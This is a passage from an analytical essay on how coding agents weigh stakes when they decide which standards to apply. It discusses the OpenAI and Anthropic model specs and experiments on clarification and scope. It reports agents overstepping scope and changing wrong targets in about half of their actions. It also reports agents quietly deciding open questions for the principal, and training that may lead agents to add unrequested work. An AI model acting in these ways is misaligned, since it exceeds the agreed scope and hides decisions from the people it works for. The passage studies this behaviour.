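The agent has to guess every input, and some guesses affect the result more than others. The demo result depends on the assumption that a question takes an hour. If the principal is at their desk and the exchange takes less than 27 minutes, asking is better than the notice.

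A wrong estimate of q does little harm if someone can easily repair the omission. If the true chance for the demo is 30% instead of 10%, the agent loses an average of 1.25 hours by using the notice and would lose 1 hour by asking a question, so the mistake wastes 15 minutes. But for the staff tool, an agent that wrongly put q at 1% would choose the notice and lose 28.55 hours on average. The agent should therefore focus on finding out whether anyone could still repair the omission after delivery.

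The agent's estimates may also be biased. If its training rewarded additions and never penalised them, it could set q too high for every standard, and the rule would then justify its habit of adding too much. One safeguard is to require the agent to name the words in the brief, or the project file, that make a standard likely to matter.

The notice works only if the principal reads it. With the demo's numbers, it is better than asking a question only if the principal is more than about 66% likely to read it. A notice in the first line of the closing message might be that likely to be read, but one in a code comment probably wouldn't be.

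Questions stop being useful when an agent asks too many. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of its permission prompts. Many of those approvals are surely right, but people who approve almost everything may stop reading the prompts. Suppose the agent asks, "Should I add a login and an audit log?" and half the time the principal says yes without thinking. The expected loss from asking then rises from 1 hour to 6.4 hours.

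It is safer for the agent to ask about a fact, such as "Will anyone use this after Thursday?", because the question has no automatic answer. The reply helps the agent decide about the login, the log and the test coverage together. Asking about 20 standards separately, at an hour each, would take longer than building the login and the log.

The rule considers one item at a time, but standards affect each other. A log of who did what is nearly useless in a program without accounts, so the example treats the two as a package. Extra work can also damage necessary work. If the login had a 5% chance of breaking the bookings, and broken bookings in front of eight colleagues meant losing 20 hours, adding the login would lose another hour on average, even if the principal wanted it.

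The chances that the principal wants each standard are also linked, because they often depend on the same fact, such as whether the office keeps the program. Suppose there are ten standards and the principal has a 10% chance of wanting each. If the chances were independent, the principal would want at least one standard 65% of the time. In the extreme case where they are completely linked, the principal wants all ten 10% of the time and none otherwise. Considering a few possible futures for the program is therefore simpler for the agent than assessing each standard separately, and a single notice can cover the whole group.

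### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI publishes the rules for its models in the Model Spec. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current edition on 29 October 2026. It says models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to what people intend.

The Model Spec ranks its rules partly by how someone can override them. Users and developers cannot override root-level rules. They can override user-level rules, but only explicitly, while context alone can override a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds that the new edition keeps this system. An agent could sort standards the same way, into those it must always apply, those that only an explicit choice can remove, and those that context can remove.

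In last year's edition, OpenAI (2025) required a model that acts for a user to have a clear, shared understanding of its scope, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable and when it must pause. The model may propose a broader scope but may not exceed the agreed one, even if doing so seems to be in the user's interest. According to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, the current edition keeps this rule and gives the example of a business trip that the model must book within 24 hours for at most $4,000. Under this rule, an agent could suggest a login that the agreed scope excludes, but could not build it.

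Under the 2025 edition, models also had to keep side effects in proportion to the goal. Even generating text counted as a possible side effect, because it may use the user's time and money. OpenAI has since moved this rule from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he mentions an opinion from Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference.

One example that Clubic describes closely resembles the problem of over-applied standards. A user has told ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. If they later ask for a chocolate cake, the model should check once and order it if they confirm. If they ask for cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask at all, presumably because the instruction was never meant for that case. Similarly, a rule requiring 90% test coverage to protect code for future maintainers has little purpose in a demo that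 no one will maintain. If that rule is in the principal's instructions, though, the agent should at least report that it fell short.

In another example, from Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), the model helps someone compare job offers. It may assume that they still want the predictable hours they once mentioned, if it states the assumption and lets them correct it. This is much like an agent omitting a standard and saying that it has done so.

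The Model Spec also contains a reason to apply standards without being asked. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that one of those values is care, which includes following relevant social and professional norms. The difficulty is deciding which norms are relevant, since an agent that considered every professional norm relevant would build the audit log. But Mowshowitz quotes a warning that models should not treat a prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An agent therefore can't justify the log just by predicting that the principal will be glad of it later.

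In its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic asks them to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. An agent that read the demo brief too literally would allow double bookings because the principal didn't forbid them, and one that read it too liberally would add the login. This is a sound aim, but an agent still needs facts about the job to know what counts as too literal or too liberal.

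For narrow tasks, Anthropic's guide to Claude Opus 5 includes a prompt that tells the model to make routine decisions itself and to check in only when different readings of the task "would lead to materially different work". If the model sees a better approach, it should say so in a sentence and continue with the task as asked.

The prompt would prevent many needless questions, but it accounts only for differences in work, not in consequences. In the Moltbook exposure, the missing protection depended on a single setting. Two readings of a brief that differ by one setting lead to almost the same work, but one of them may expose thousands of people's data. A principal who uses this prompt could also tell the model to check in when different readings would lead to very different amounts of harm.

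Models may not follow the rules published for them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* notes that OpenAI's report on an earlier coding model, GPT-5.3 Codex, does not clearly test whether the model pauses for clarification when it should.

### Do agents respond to stakes?

Ji and colleagues tested whether agents become more careful when a mistake would do more damage. Their 69 tasks involve running software systems, such as deleting old code branches, undoing a release or silencing an alert. They wrote each request in 32 versions, for a total of 2,208 requests. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they named its target, and whether the action would affect a contained system or a shared or live one, where a mistake could spread and nobody could undo it. The correct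 action was the same in every version of a task, and the agents ran without confirmation prompts.

A careful agent would hesitate more often before touching a live system, but these agents behaved almost the same in both cases:

| Result | Contained system | Shared or live system |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted | 65.5% | 64.0% |
| When it acted, it changed a wrong target | 37.3% | 37.6% |
| When it acted, it went beyond the necessary scope | 54.9% | 54.3% |
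| When it acted, it did the right thing and nothing more | 42.4% | 43.0% |

How precisely the request named the target mattered far more. When it identified a unique target, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and went no further than necessary. With the vaguest descriptions, the share fell to 8.6%. This fits Qu and colleagues' finding that removing a written passage on consent made agents overstep more often. Agents seem to rely more on what the text specifies than on how dangerous the situation is.

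The agents also asked more questions as the target became less clear, but the stakes had little effect on how often they asked. Ji and colleagues suggest that when the target is unclear, the agent has an obvious question to ask, such as which of three branches the user means. Greater danger doesn't leave a detail missing from the request in this way. When an agent is deciding how strictly to apply a standard, however, the stakes are often the missing detail, and the agent could ask about them directly.

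How often agents asked also depended on the model and the product it ran in. In the open-source agent OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 10.5% of runs in OpenCode but 31.8% in OpenAI's own Codex, perhaps because Codex has a built-in way for the model to ask.

This is good evidence that those agents paid little attention to stated stakes, but stronger models may behave differently. Ji and colleagues changed only the wording of the requests, so an agent that inspected the system would have found the same setup in both versions. The tasks tested which object an agent changes and how far it goes, not how strictly it applies a professional standard.

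Agents do sometimes respond to stakes. In the experiment by Deng and colleagues, adding "ready for production" to a request more than halved the rate at which known security flaws came back. That phrase changes what counts as a good result, because it describes what the finished program must be fit for. Mentioning a live system only implies that a mistake would do more harm, without changing the task. This could explain why the two experiments had different results, but they also used different models and different kinds of work.

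A much smaller experiment tested whether agents ask when a brief leaves a real decision open. The agents had to add an "expedite" option to a program with one queue for returns and another for the warehouse. Neither the request nor the project settled whether the option belonged to one queue or both. The agents had a question tool and instructions to use it if they could not make a defensible choice. In five of nine runs, the agent asked and stopped. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, twice for the returns queue alone and twice for both, and every test passed. In 12 earlier runs, where the request settled the question, the agents chose correctly every time.

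Nine runs of a single invented task can't establish how often agents ask in general. But the four runs in which the agent didn't ask show how it can make the principal's decision without any test revealing it.

### A direct test with paired briefs

Pairs of briefs that differ in only one fact could also show whether agents adjust standards to the stakes. One brief in a pair might end with "We will delete it after the meeting" and the other with "300 staff will use it from next week". Neither brief should name a standard or use phrases like "ready for production", which come close to asking for strict treatment.

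When experts decide what each version needs, they will find that some parts of a standard, such as readable text, belong in both. Others, such as a complete accessibility report, might belong in neither. The parts that only the version for 300 staff needs are the most informative, because an agent can get them right in both versions only by responding to the changed fact. With invented results, the comparison might look like this:

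| Agent | Parts met for 300 staff | Parts met for the demo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds everything | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Adds nothing | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Responds to the stakes | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

In the first column of results, the shortfall from 100% is under-application. In the second, the whole percentage is over-application. The difference between the columns isn't enough to compare agents, because an agent with 50% and 10% has the same 40-point gap as one with 90% and 50% but makes different mistakes. The researchers could also convert the mistakes into hours, but the ranking of the agents would then depend on the weights they chose.

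A third version of each brief could leave the fact out. The researchers would then record how the agent deals with the gap, using the scheme from *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026). It sorts responses by whether the agent asks a clarifying question, states an assumption and goes ahead, or shows no sign of noticing the gap. An agent that fills the demo with invented names and explains why would belong in the second category.

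The test would also need many runs, since the same agent can produce different programs from the same brief. Researchers would need nearly 400 runs of each version to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often an agent meets one part of a standard. They should spread these runs over many different jobs, so that the result doesn't depend on one program. Pairs of briefs that differ only in an irrelevant fact, such as the name of the meeting room, would show how large a difference can arise by chance.

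The researchers could also move the decisive fact from the brief to an attached file, such as an email announcing the tool to all 300 staff. If an agent builds the login when the brief mentions the staff but not when only the email does, it responds to stakes it is told about but doesn't look for them. A principal could correct that by telling the agent to read the attachments first. If an agent ignores the fact even when it is in the brief, its developer would probably have to change its training.
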